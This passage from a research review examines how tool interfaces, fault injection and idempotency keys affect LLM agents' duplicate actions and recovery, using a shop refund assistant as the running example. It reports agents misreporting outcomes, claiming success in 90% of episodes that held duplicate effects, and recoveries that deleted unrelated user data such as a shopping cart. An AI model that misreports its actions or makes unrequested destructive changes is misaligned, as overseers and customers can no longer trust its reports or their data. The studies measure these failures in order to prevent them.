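The catalogue also leaves out the order of effects within a run, with one exception for conflicts between separate runs. An assistant that skipped both look-ups, paid one refund and sent an accurate email would avoid all eight anomalies but break the shop's first ordering rule. The shop therefore needs a monitor for the order of calls as well as a service that can settle or safely repeat a payment.

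Inaccurate tool descriptions are a more serious gap, because the remedies depend on the description being true. Li's second result assumes that the service carries out the request for each key only once. If `issue_refund` accepts a key but ignores it, an agent that retries until it gets a reply could pay the customer many times, and would do more damage than an agent that didn't know about keys. Trofimov and Novikov exclude such tools from their catalogue and recommend that a contract distinguish between established, assumed and unknown properties. For older systems, even an honest developer may not know which of these categories a property belongs in. Wang notes that software can't always determine from an existing service whether a repeated request is harmless, so the people who run the service may have to supply that information.

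## Experiments that change the interface and hold the task fixed

Wang's condition shows when no agent can guarantee a safe next step, but a model may still guess well in those cases. Researchers measure how often models go wrong, and how much a better interface helps, by giving the same model the same task several times and changing only the interface.

To test whether a missing idempotency key causes duplicate refunds, researchers could run the assistant twice with the same customer message and the same lost reply from the payment service, letting `issue_refund` accept a key in only one run. Models vary from run to run, so they would need to repeat the comparison. If second payments keep appearing only in the runs without a key, the missing key is the cause. Most benchmarks instead fix the tools and compare models.

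### Prose, schemas and structured errors

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether a schema works better than a description in words. Their agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, measurements, settings and code. It got its tools in one of three versions:

- prose documentation;
- JSON Schemas;
- JSON Schemas with structured error messages, which gave details of the faulty field.

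Sigdel and Baral generated the prose and the schemas from the same master specification, so neither contained rules that the other lacked. They used one model, eight tasks, three random seeds and four step limits ranging from 3 to 12. They excluded 12 runs that timed out, leaving 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schemas | Schemas with structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
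| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid but useless calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A valid call counted as useless if it did not fit any acceptable way to solve the task, given what the agent had found so far. Schemas reduced malformed calls by about a third, but valid but useless calls more than tripled. Some of that rise is expected, because a model that makes more valid calls has more chances to make a useless one.

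The study can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work, because no run succeeded. The model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The three seeds may have added little, because the software was set to choose tokens deterministically. Structured errors didn't change these averages, but a model this weak may not have been able to use them.

### The same actions behind different schemas

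A developer who uses schemas still has to choose which tools to offer. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of tools in 31 ways. Software translated each call back into the original action, so every version could produce the same results. They tested nine open models on all 32 versions, including the original, and two closed models on 13 of them. Each model received the same 2,748 requests, involving things like thermostats, calendars and media players.

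Some rewrites changed only the surface, such as the order of the arguments. Others would turn `issue_refund` into one of these:

- one merged tool for the whole shop, with an `operation` argument that selects the refund, a look-up or the email;
- a refund tool that takes a handle in place of the order number, plus a separate tool that finds the handle;
- a tool that lists the available functions and their arguments, plus a tool that runs whichever function the model names;
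- a transaction of five calls, which open the refund, set the order number, set the amount, set the reason and commit.

The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after three attempts to raise them. One attempt gave the model a single-sentence instruction on how to use the version of the interface being tested. Another used constrained decoding to force the first call to match the schema. The third trained the model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven versions of the interface.

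| Version | Success | With instruction | With constrained first call | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | not tested | 77% | 81% |
| Merged tool | 36% | 64% | 65% | 79% |
| Handle from a look-up | 77% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| List, then run | 7% | 52% | 9% | 75% |
| Five-call transaction | 28% | 34% | 17% | 62% |

In the transaction version, agents tried to commit before setting every argument, committed twice or never committed. Splitting an action into steps had added order rules that the original tool did not have, and constrained decoding made the results worse. Qwen3-4B followed the protocol in 97% of tests that asked for one action at a time, so a developer who tried out the tool with one simple request would probably not notice the problem.

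Newer models did much better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored between 75% and 84% on the hardest multi-call versions. But Qwen3.5-27B fell from 84% to 20% when a merged tool put the arguments for every operation into one shared object. The two closed models' scores each varied by 32 points between versions, mostly because of the versions that listed all 168 functions at once.

Many failures came from calls written in the wrong form. With the merged tool, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 7%, but it would have scored 69 points higher if the software had carried out its rejected calls. The model often chose the right action but called it by the original tool's name. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks and tested two models on them. Merging the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by as much as 67 points, while the transaction version never lowered it by more than 10.

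These results aren't evidence against the single `refund_order` tool, because its own code fixes the sequence. The merged tools in the study put many separate operations behind one name, and the model still had to choose among them and order them. MCP's handles most resemble the version with a look-up, which didn't hurt Qwen3-4B's performance.

A task counted as solved if the agent carried out exactly the required actions, each the right number of times, in any order. An agent that issued a second refund would therefore fail, but one that paid the refund before checking the policy would pass.

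### Six sets of tools for the same coding work

Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues ran a similar comparison with coding agents. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, had three models attempt 65 software issues ten times with each of six sets of tools, for 11,700 runs in total. The baseline was bash, a general command line. Four other sets added something to bash:

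- simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files;
- a search tool that accepts ordinary language;
- a tool for recording hypotheses;
- a scratchpad for free-form notes.

The sixth set replaced bash with Python programs. All six sets allowed roughly the same operations, and each model solved a similar share of the issues whichever set it used.

The simple file tools made the agents more consistent. The estimated chance that nine attempts at the same issue would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

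For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, edits that left the code broken fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01. But actions aimed at the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stricter tools reported mistakes that had produced no error in bash. Structure mainly removed errors of form, as it did with the schemas that Sigdel and Baral tested.

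The search tool led agents to read more of the relevant files, but they still wrote similar fixes. The tools for recording thoughts made little difference, because agents mostly used them to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway.

The agents worked on copies of the code, and hidden tests scored the final version. An agent could make its edits in a bad order, or repeat one, without lowering its score if the final code worked, whereas a shop's assistant can't keep revising a refund until it is right.

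### Information and guarantees after a failed call

AFT-Bench, Wang's set of experiments, comes closest to the refund problem. It varies what an agent can find out or rely on after a fault. Each pair of runs had the same task, starting state, model and fault, but one run had a weaker interface than the other. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| The stronger interface adds | Fault | Pairs | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
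|---|---|---|---|---|
| a way to resume the same request | the request is interrupted | 72 | recovery up 100.0 | 100.0 to 100.0 |
| a lasting record of the request | the running program loses its memory | 72 | recovery up 100.0 | 100.0 to 100.0 |
| protection against repeated effects | the action succeeds but its reply is lost | 72 | duplicate effects down 56.9 | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| conditions that must hold when a change is made | data or permissions change after the agent plans | 72 | unsafe commits down 50.0 | 30.6 to 68.1 |
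| a check of the final state | the tool reports the wrong outcome | 144 | false claims about the outcome down 27.8 | 18.1 to 37.5 |

That is 41 fewer runs with a duplicate effect, 36 fewer with an unsafe commit and 40 fewer with a false claim. An unsafe commit is a change that the agent should no longer make, such as paying a refund when the shop has withdrawn its permission to do so since the policy check. AFT-Bench counts a refusal as correct in such cases, so an agent couldn't score well just by completing every request.

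Agents made false claims of both success and failure. The check reduced these claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT, whose more cautious reports already avoided them. GPT also gained less from protection against duplicates. The two recovery mechanisms gave the full 100 points for all three models. The comparison between models used only eight groups of tasks, so Wang uses it to interpret the results, not to confirm a difference.

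The 100-point gains seem close to inevitable, because no model can resume an interrupted request if the weaker interface offers no way to do so. These results mainly confirm that the test works and that a better model can't make up for the missing operation.

The stronger interface gave the agent more information and also made actions safe to repeat, and either change could have reduced duplicates. A shop that only added "this refund is safe to repeat" to a tool's description would get the information without the protection. Separating the two effects would require a third version in which the service removes duplicates but the agent doesn't know it. The result supports putting the guarantee in the tool's contract at least as much as it supports writing richer descriptions.

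Wang repeated the safety tests with a SQLite database instead of an in-memory simulation. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones produced none.

### One call at a time or a whole program

In all these studies, the agent requests actions through tool calls, except with one of the Microsoft toolsets. An agent can also write a program that calls many tools, an approach sometimes called code mode or programmatic tool calling. CodeAct, a 2024 method, popularised the idea. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an MCP version in which the model writes its whole plan as one program. The program runs outside the model's context, and the agent receives only the final result.

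For the broken lamp, the program might be:

```python
order = find_order(order_id="A1042")
policy = check_policy(order_id="A1042", reason="damaged")

if policy["allowed"]:
    refund = issue_refund(
        order_id="A1042",
        amount_cents=min(order["price_cents"], policy["max_cents"]),
        reason="damaged",
    )
    email_customer(text=f"Refund sent. Receipt: {refund['receipt']}")
```

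This program fixes the order of the calls. Python won't run `issue_refund` until `check_policy` has returned, and the program takes the amount directly from the look-ups, so the model can't miscopy it. But the model could just as easily write a program that issues the refund before checking the policy, or issues it twice.

The schema check also covers less, because the tool that runs the code typically requires only a string. Any program passes the check, including one that pays refunds in a loop, so the harness has to check each call separately as the program makes it.

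In return, the harness can read the plan before any call runs. A checker could follow each path through the lamp program and confirm that every refund comes after a policy check. If the tools declare what they return, it could also catch a misspelled field. It can't predict what the tools will return, and for programs in a full language like Python, no checker can always determine how many times a call will run. A restricted language without open-ended loops would make the number of calls easier to determine.

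If the customer has to choose between money and a replacement, the program has to stop after the policy check so the agent can ask.

### When a program stops halfway

Suppose `issue_refund` returns a field called `receipt_id`, but the program reads `receipt`. The service pays the refund, then Python stops with a missing-field error on the last line, before sending the email. If the model corrects the name and reruns the whole program, the customer gets a second refund.

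If the model had made separate calls, the result of the successful refund would already be in the conversation, but a program may lose that result when it stops. The harness could return a list of completed calls along with the error, so that the model can write a program for the remaining steps. An idempotency key would also prevent a duplicate refund, unless the program generates a new key each time it runs.

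A syntax error is harmless because Python parses the whole program before running it, so the program stops before it calls any tool. Errors during the run are dangerous because some tools may already have run, and a wrong guess about what a tool returns can easily cause one.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) measured the effect of telling the model what each tool returns. Rai preregistered the main comparisons and used 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, from billing to calendars. A task counted as solved only if the simulation ended in the right state.

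| Model | Success with JSON calls | Success with code, results not described | Success with code, results described | Tokens per task, JSON calls | Tokens per task, code with results described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

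Without the descriptions of tool results, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON calls. When the descriptions were included, all three models did better with code, though Gemma's gain could be due to chance. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and MCP's output schemas might not help as much. Still, the findings give developers a good reason to include these optional schemas in tool definitions. Rai leaves to future work the checking of programs against the declared results before they run.

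### How well models write these programs

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark. Of 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra each gained 10.6 percentage points with code.

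The average over all 14 models was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because three models did very badly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the characters `\n` instead of a line break, so their longer programs failed to run. The smaller and earlier GPT-5-nano avoided this mistake with the same instructions.

Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tests that needed up to 70. It made every call in 75% of tests that needed 72, and in none that needed 100. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 with JSON, so this isn't a general limit of JSON calls.

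Patel and colleagues also tested chains in which one call needs the result of another. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code, while GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4%. But the tools only returned their arguments. One task asked for the circumference of a circle, then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The model's program calculated the circumference itself and passed it to the second tool. A refund assistant can't calculate the shop's policy this way, so it has to use what `check_policy` returns.

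In the Microsoft study, Python agents solved about as many issues as bash agents but took fewer steps. The average fell from 77 to 46 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 65 to 47 for Kimi K2.5 and from 80 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Python didn't make the agents more consistent. Qwen3-Coder-30B's estimated chance of solving the same issue nine times in a row was 2.0% with bash and 0.2% with Python.

The experiments therefore give strong evidence that code reduces cost and reasonably good evidence that it improves success, at least for recent models and well-described tools. They provide little evidence about safety after a partial failure. None deliberately stopped a program between a payment and the next step, then checked whether the agent paid again.

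### Applying the results to deployed agents

These experiments can show that an interface causes a difference in behaviour, because they hold everything else fixed. A survey of working agents can't easily do this, since a company with better tools may also have better models, more careful developers and easier tasks.

The size of an effect is harder to generalize. AFT-Bench caused a fault in every relevant run because it was built to identify mechanisms, but in practice the benefit depends on how often faults occur. If a payment service loses one reply in 10,000, a million refunds would produce 100 lost replies, and a reduction of 56.9 percentage points would prevent about 57 double payments. If the service loses one reply in 100, the same reduction would prevent about 5,700. Shops would also benefit less if their harness already checked for an earlier payment before retrying.

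Results also depend on a model's training. Qwen3-4B's success on the list-then-run version rose from 7% to 75% with training, although the interface stayed the same. A new interface may therefore do worse in an experiment than a familiar one only because models haven't been trained on it. Training on some versions didn't prepare the model for new kinds of change, so a good score on one set of tools may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 tasks from the intended use were enough to rank the versions fairly reliably for a given model.

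Most of these scores also give little information about the order of actions. The schema-bias study counted actions, the Microsoft study tested the finished code, and Rai checked the final state. None of these studies ran the more specific experiment the shop needs. It would use the same assistant and the same customers, with and without a required approval number from `check_policy`, and count the refunds attempted and paid before the check.

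## Experiments that inject faults into tool calls

Payment services rarely lose replies, and when they do, the agent's record can't show what happened, so researchers cause the faults themselves. In a fault-injection experiment, the agent makes a valid call to a test service, and the test software makes that call time out, take effect late, run twice or stop halfway. The software also records every effect in a ledger that the agent can't see. If the refund assistant retries after a timeout, the ledger shows whether the customer received 40 dollars or 80, regardless of what the assistant wrote in its email.

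AFT-Bench injected faults to compare interfaces. Other studies inject them to find out whether better models can prevent the damage or the services they call have to change. A shop can wait for better models if strong models recover from every fault, but the payment service has to change if there are faults that no model recovers from.

### How LIMBO works

Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents use them for twelve kinds of office task, such as billing three customers and then notifying the finance team. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. An agent can also let time pass on a simulated clock, or hand a problem to a simulated human operator, who looks up the truth and answers after 15 minutes on that clock.

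LIMBO injects twelve faults. Four are clear refusals, such as a rate limit, where the error shows that the service did nothing. The other eight, which include the timeouts, don't show what happened. As a check, Li compared agents' first actions after identical timeouts with different hidden outcomes. The actions matched in 87% of these pairs, about as often as in pairs with the same outcome (82%), so the agents weren't picking up clues about the outcome.

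Li tested nine models in a minimal harness, and some of them also in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, three harnesses that people use for real work. The tests, including the variations described below, came to 25,930 episodes. The table shows how often agents in the minimal harness duplicated an effect. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

| What the service did | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
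|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the request, but the reply was lost | timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out the request, then returned an error | server error | 8% | 47% |
| Carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it | timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| Received the request twice | success | 74% | 75% |

### Where better models nearly solve the problem

The first row shows the fault from the refund run, which frontier models almost never get wrong. After a timeout, they look for the earlier write before sending another. When a request had never run, agents still finished the job in 99% of episodes and created duplicates in 0.6%, so they don't avoid duplicates by giving up.

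*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) found similar competence with real software. Its agents had to create an issue and write a report in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The injected faults included requests that never arrived and writes whose replies were lost. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, while the much older GPT-4o mini reached the right final state in 67 of 96 runs. The harness had its own automatic recovery, so these results don't reflect the models' ability alone.

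Newer models also do better on late requests, the third row of the table. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of those episodes, GPT-6 Sol in 46% and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. In one episode, a post to LinkedIn announcing a company's release timed out and was missing from the list of recent posts. Claude Opus 5.5 posted again, and the original appeared soon afterwards, so the release was announced twice. In its run of the same episode, Astra avoided the duplicate by asking the human operator.

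A model can avoid duplicates if it checks whether a write took effect before resending it, and hands over when it can't tell. Among the late-request episodes in which agents did not resend the write, 99% ended with each effect happening exactly once. A future model that always followed this policy might avoid duplicates after a timeout without help from the service.

But it would need help from a person. LIMBO's operator normally answers and is always right, whereas the lamp shop's staff may be no more able to see the payment company's records than the assistant is. The instruction to do everything exactly once also helped the models. When Li removed it, duplicates after late requests rose from 58% to 71% across six models. For the frontier models on faults that a check could resolve, the increase was much smaller, from 4% to 7%.

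### Where careful models still fail

Agents that check whether a request went through before resending it can still create a duplicate if the original request runs late, because the check finds nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still created a duplicate. Almost all were using records that update slowly, and they waited out the documented update delay, but the original request hadn't run yet.

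Li also had the harness enforce longer waits. When every late request took 90 seconds, a harness with an assumed limit of two minutes achieved exactly-once results in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour limit achieved them in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every write and a harness that attached them, the rate was 94% and the average episode took a minute and a half.

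Giving models a way to check whether a write went through can even lead to more duplicates. Frontier models duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to check, but 28% of those they could check against up-to-date records. They usually asked the operator when they had no records, but when they had them, they took an empty list to mean the write had not happened. If the lamp shop added past refunds to `find_order`, it should also warn the assistant not to rely on an empty list.

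In a double-delivery fault, the agent sends one request, the network delivers it twice, and the agent receives an ordinary success response, so the model has no evidence of the fault. All eight models in the table produced duplicate effects in 74% or 75% of these episodes. In the rest, the write was naturally safe to repeat or already carried an idempotency key.

Li then built a harness that had access to the outcome of every request, including those still in transit, and suppressed any unnecessary retry. Even with this information, which no real harness could have, it achieved exactly-once results in only 87% of faulted episodes. Of the 105 remaining failures that involved duplicates, 95% came from double delivery of writes that didn't accept keys.

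### Model, harness or contract

Li compared the three factors by fitting a statistical model of which episodes contained duplicates, then applying a Shapley decomposition. This method adds each factor to the model in every possible order and averages how much it improves the fit. How the factors compare depends on whether an immediate check can reveal what happened.

| Share of explained variation | A check can reveal the outcome | A check can't reveal it |
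|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

These shares depend on which models and tools Li included. In the harness experiment, which used only strong models, the model's share in the first column fell to 39%, because the models differed less from one another. Li added the split between the two columns after seeing that the planned analysis mixed them. That analysis gave the contract 36% and the model 9%.

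Changing the contract provides more direct evidence. Li added an optional idempotency key to every write that wasn't already safe to repeat, told agents about it in the tool description, and changed nothing else. Four models attached keys in 98% of faulted episodes. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% after late requests, and from 74% to 7% after double delivery.

The choice of harness made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated actions. In all four harnesses, it did so in 35% to 37% of the relevant episodes without keys, and in none when keys were available. But when Li made the harness retry calls automatically without the model seeing it, as many software libraries do, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

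One guard checked the records before letting an identical write through, attached keys where it could, and told the model about both steps. It raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for mai-code-1.1-flash, the weakest of the four models. But GPT-6 Sol apparently relied on the promised check and asked the operator less often, and its duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

The agents' reports would have revealed few of these errors. Of the 1,279 episodes with duplicates, agents claimed success in 90% and listed nothing as uncertain in 80%.

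### Adding a check before each retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that, after an ambiguous failure, reads the state of the service and resends the request only if the effect is missing. Strong models now tend to do this unprompted. The experiment compared agents with and without the wrapper at three fault levels, in 300 runs, using one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice.

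At the highest level, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The customer task's success rate rose from 64% to 100%. These gains are probably larger than a typical developer would see, because the agent without the wrapper was instructed to retry without checking and to omit keys.

A smaller test on the customer task separated checking from retrying:

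| After an unclear failure | Duplicates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 42% | 58% |
| Check, and never retry | 20% | 80% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | 28% | 72% |

Checking accounts for most of the benefit here, and retrying may have added some harm.

Li rebuilt this wrapper and tested it on four newer models. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for mai-code-1.1-flash, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and fell by one percentage point for the other two. The wrapper seems to help mainly when the model itself is careless.

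### Choosing the next step from the evidence

After a check, the agent may still be able to wait, check again, resend with a key, continue with another part of the job, undo something or ask for help. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses among these options. The planner lists every state of the world that fits the evidence and excludes any action that would cause a new violation in even one of these states. It then looks several steps ahead for the action most likely to lead to a job it can prove is finished. After a refund timeout, it might resend while the key is valid but look for other evidence once the key has expired.

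Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each attempted 29 test cases with and without the planner's suggestions. In both conditions, they had the same evidence and filter for unsafe actions. The models provably finished 30 of 58 attempts with suggestions, compared with 9 without. The filter rejected 123 unsafe proposals with suggestions and 317 without. In cases with expired keys, the models finished all four attempts with suggestions and none without.

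The planner may be unnecessary. In a separate test without language models, it finished 28 of 37 cases, but so did three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules that favoured checking and waiting. Across all 37 cases, the planner took 9.5 seconds to choose its actions, while the fixed rules took about 0.1 seconds. Once the developer knows what the service guarantees, ordinary code can apparently make many of these decisions. However, the test was easier than real use because every method received a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, which a real payment service wouldn't provide.

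Advice can also make recovery worse. In Gupta's main experiment, agents that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder to continue or a list of the unfinished steps with advice. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the reminder and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the reminder worked, the agent had met a temporary rate limit. The advice was to report the job as incomplete if a step remained blocked, so the agent stopped when waiting would have worked. In another experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice during bursts of server errors, with 17 losses and no wins. Revised advice that included what had actually run raised GPT-4o mini's correct final states from 72 to 82 of 96.

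### Recoveries that do other kinds of harm

Experiments that count duplicates can miss other damage. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for such damage in naturally occurring failures rather than injected ones. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents write Python programs that call many tools. Sometimes a program changed something before it crashed, and the agent then wrote another program to continue. The refund program that pays the customer and then stops on a missing field fails in a similar way.

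Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 possible cases of partial change and replayed them. They compared the database before the failed program, just after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases they could confirm the partial change and judge what followed. The recovery did harm in 30 of these, and in all 30 the harm remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated the rate of harmful recovery at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

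Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. Four deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier. The other six made a new change that was wrong. In one of these, the agent created an address with the text of a message in the street field. A schema that requires only text in that field would accept this address.

These errors are hard to catch by looking for repeated calls. In the wider sample, a rule based on repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. A monitor would have to compare the changes with what the user asked for.

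The 24.6% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for current agents. One model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 77 of the 143 cases, only 9 of the 200 sampled cases used models from 2026, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app. Some of the wrong first-time changes may also have been ordinary planning errors that would have happened without the crash.

### Are idempotency keys enough?

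Outside LIMBO, the strongest evidence for idempotency keys comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*. They ran the same workflows with and without a fault, and measured recovery only where the agent had succeeded without one. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents recovered from a lost reply in 33% of cases when services honoured keys in only three of the 12 workflows. When all the services honoured them, agents recovered in 97% of cases and created no duplicates.

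Xu's results look less favourable. Xu replayed 96 saved model responses through several versions of a harness, running 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version produced no repeated effects, while each simpler version produced 117. Xu then kept the keys but switched off reconciliation, the step in which the harness queries the service after a crash to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the effect, the harness couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation on, it always could. Without reconciliation, the lamp shop's customer would get exactly one refund, but the assistant couldn't determine whether to send the email.

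The two findings are compatible because the harnesses handle keys differently. Li assumes in the proof that the agent resends the request and the service returns the original result, so the agent also learns the outcome from the retry. Xu's harness reports a repeated request for an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't send it again. The key protects the customer, but the harness never uses it to recover the missing reply.

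Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. It also marked an action as finished only if evidence had been saved, so 75 of 100 faults in saving that evidence left the action unresolved.

The results differ more sharply for actions that stop halfway. In LIMBO, keys reduced duplicates in interrupted batches from 25% to zero, because the service resumed each batch where it had stopped. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step workflows and found that agents with a key for each call never recovered. Checking before retrying worked in 26% of cases, all from a single workflow. In another workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. However, none of these four workflows was among the three whose services honoured keys, so the result shows that sending a key to a service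 that ignores it achieves nothing, but doesn't test what Li tested. Neither study includes the informative case, a service that honours keys but can't resume partial work.

The studies also differ on whether models use keys properly. In LIMBO, agents retried 432 late requests with the original key and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two more cases the agent changed the key for the retry, and both led to duplicates. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the right key in all 40 decisions under each wording they tried. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string".

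Trofimov and Novikov had worse results in a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, which had to label each operation itself while rewriting crashed programs. The model did harm in 6 of 17 continuations without keys, in 5 with keys, and in 7 when the harness also blocked every write that lacked a key. It often gave the same operation a new label, so the key didn't match the earlier one.

A harness could assign the keys instead, but it would have to recognise when two calls are meant as the same action. Trofimov and Novikov calculated the effect of deriving each key from the contents of the call. The keys would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the harness compared the contents. In 30 episodes, they would also have matched writes that the task required. For instance, an agent may need to add the same lamp again after emptying a cart, and a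 harness that treated this as a repeat would leave the customer without the lamp.

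## Benchmarks that score the whole task

Fault-injection tests such as LIMBO keep a hidden ledger of everything an agent changes. Most early tool-use benchmarks checked much less, comparing one call with a reference call. Newer ones give the agent a whole job in a simulated business and inspect the database afterwards. This catches a duplicate refund, because the payment records are wrong. It usually doesn't catch a refund paid before the policy check, because the check only reads data. The database looks the same whether the agent made the check before the refund, after it or not at all.

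### From one call to several turns

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that began by checking the form of calls. Its scorer parses each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments, and compares the tree with a reference answer. Other tests offer only unsuitable functions, and the right answer is to call none of them. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that a call can get full marks even if the agent should have asked the user first, has already made the same call or is overwriting data it never read.

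Later versions of BFCL added conversations in which the agent works with simulated software that keeps its state between calls. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes 200 of these tasks. They typically last 3 to 10 turns and involve a file system, a social media account, support tickets and math tools. Some variants remove a function the agent needs or leave out a required detail.

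Kovalenko and Redchych ran several open models on single-turn prompts and on conversations, and the small models did far worse on the conversations. The single-turn prompts in this table need either one call or a few calls at once.

| Model | Single-turn accuracy | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.2% | 13.5% |
| Falcon3-3B | 53.2% | 1.0% |

Stronger models can do well on the conversations too, but a run with a good final score may still include calls that could not run when the agent made them. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a sample of 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks. When the agent wrote a plan and then followed it, it succeeded in 94% of them. Rezaeian and colleagues then replayed each trace and checked whether every call could run at the point where the agent made it. The tool had to exist, the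 arguments had to fit the schema, any explicit preconditions had to hold, and identifiers had to refer to something current. Only 47% of the traces passed at every step.

Even if all of those clean runs succeeded, the other 47 percentage points of success must have come from the 53% of runs that contained a bad call, so at least about 89% of the runs with a bad call still succeeded. When a model checked the plan before the agent started, the share of clean runs rose to 94%.

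A clean trace in this sense can still break the shop's rules. If `issue_refund` pays every request, a refund issued before the policy check runs without error and counts as executable. The measure detects calls that the software rejects, many of which are harmless because they change nothing.

### Milestones and unintended changes

ToolSandbox tests agents on hidden dependencies between tools. For example, a phone assistant may have to switch on mobile service before it can send a text, even though the schema for sending texts doesn't include this requirement. The benchmark also simulates a user. Its scorer checks for milestones, which are conditions the agent should meet during the run or at the end, and for forbidden states and events.

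Milestones can test the order of actions, which a comparison of final databases can't do. A refund task could have one milestone for the policy check and a later one for the payment. But someone has to write these conditions for each task, and the scorer won't detect a skipped step that no milestone covers.

AppWorld checks side effects more thoroughly. After each run, unit tests check the final database of its nine simulated apps for the requested changes and for unwanted ones. If the refund assistant paid the right customer but also emptied that customer's shopping cart, it would fail, whereas it would pass a test that looked only for the refund. But AppWorld's tests can't detect whether the agent read the policy before it paid.

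### Business rules and a simulated customer

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") comes closest to the refund assistant's job. The agent receives a company's written rules, a set of tools and a customer played by another language model. The original version had 165 tasks in online retail and air travel. Victor Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-Bench to June 2025 and τ³-Bench to 18 March 2026. τ²-Bench added telephone support tasks in which the customer also operates tools, and τ³-Bench added a banking domain, voice conversations and corrections to earlier tasks.

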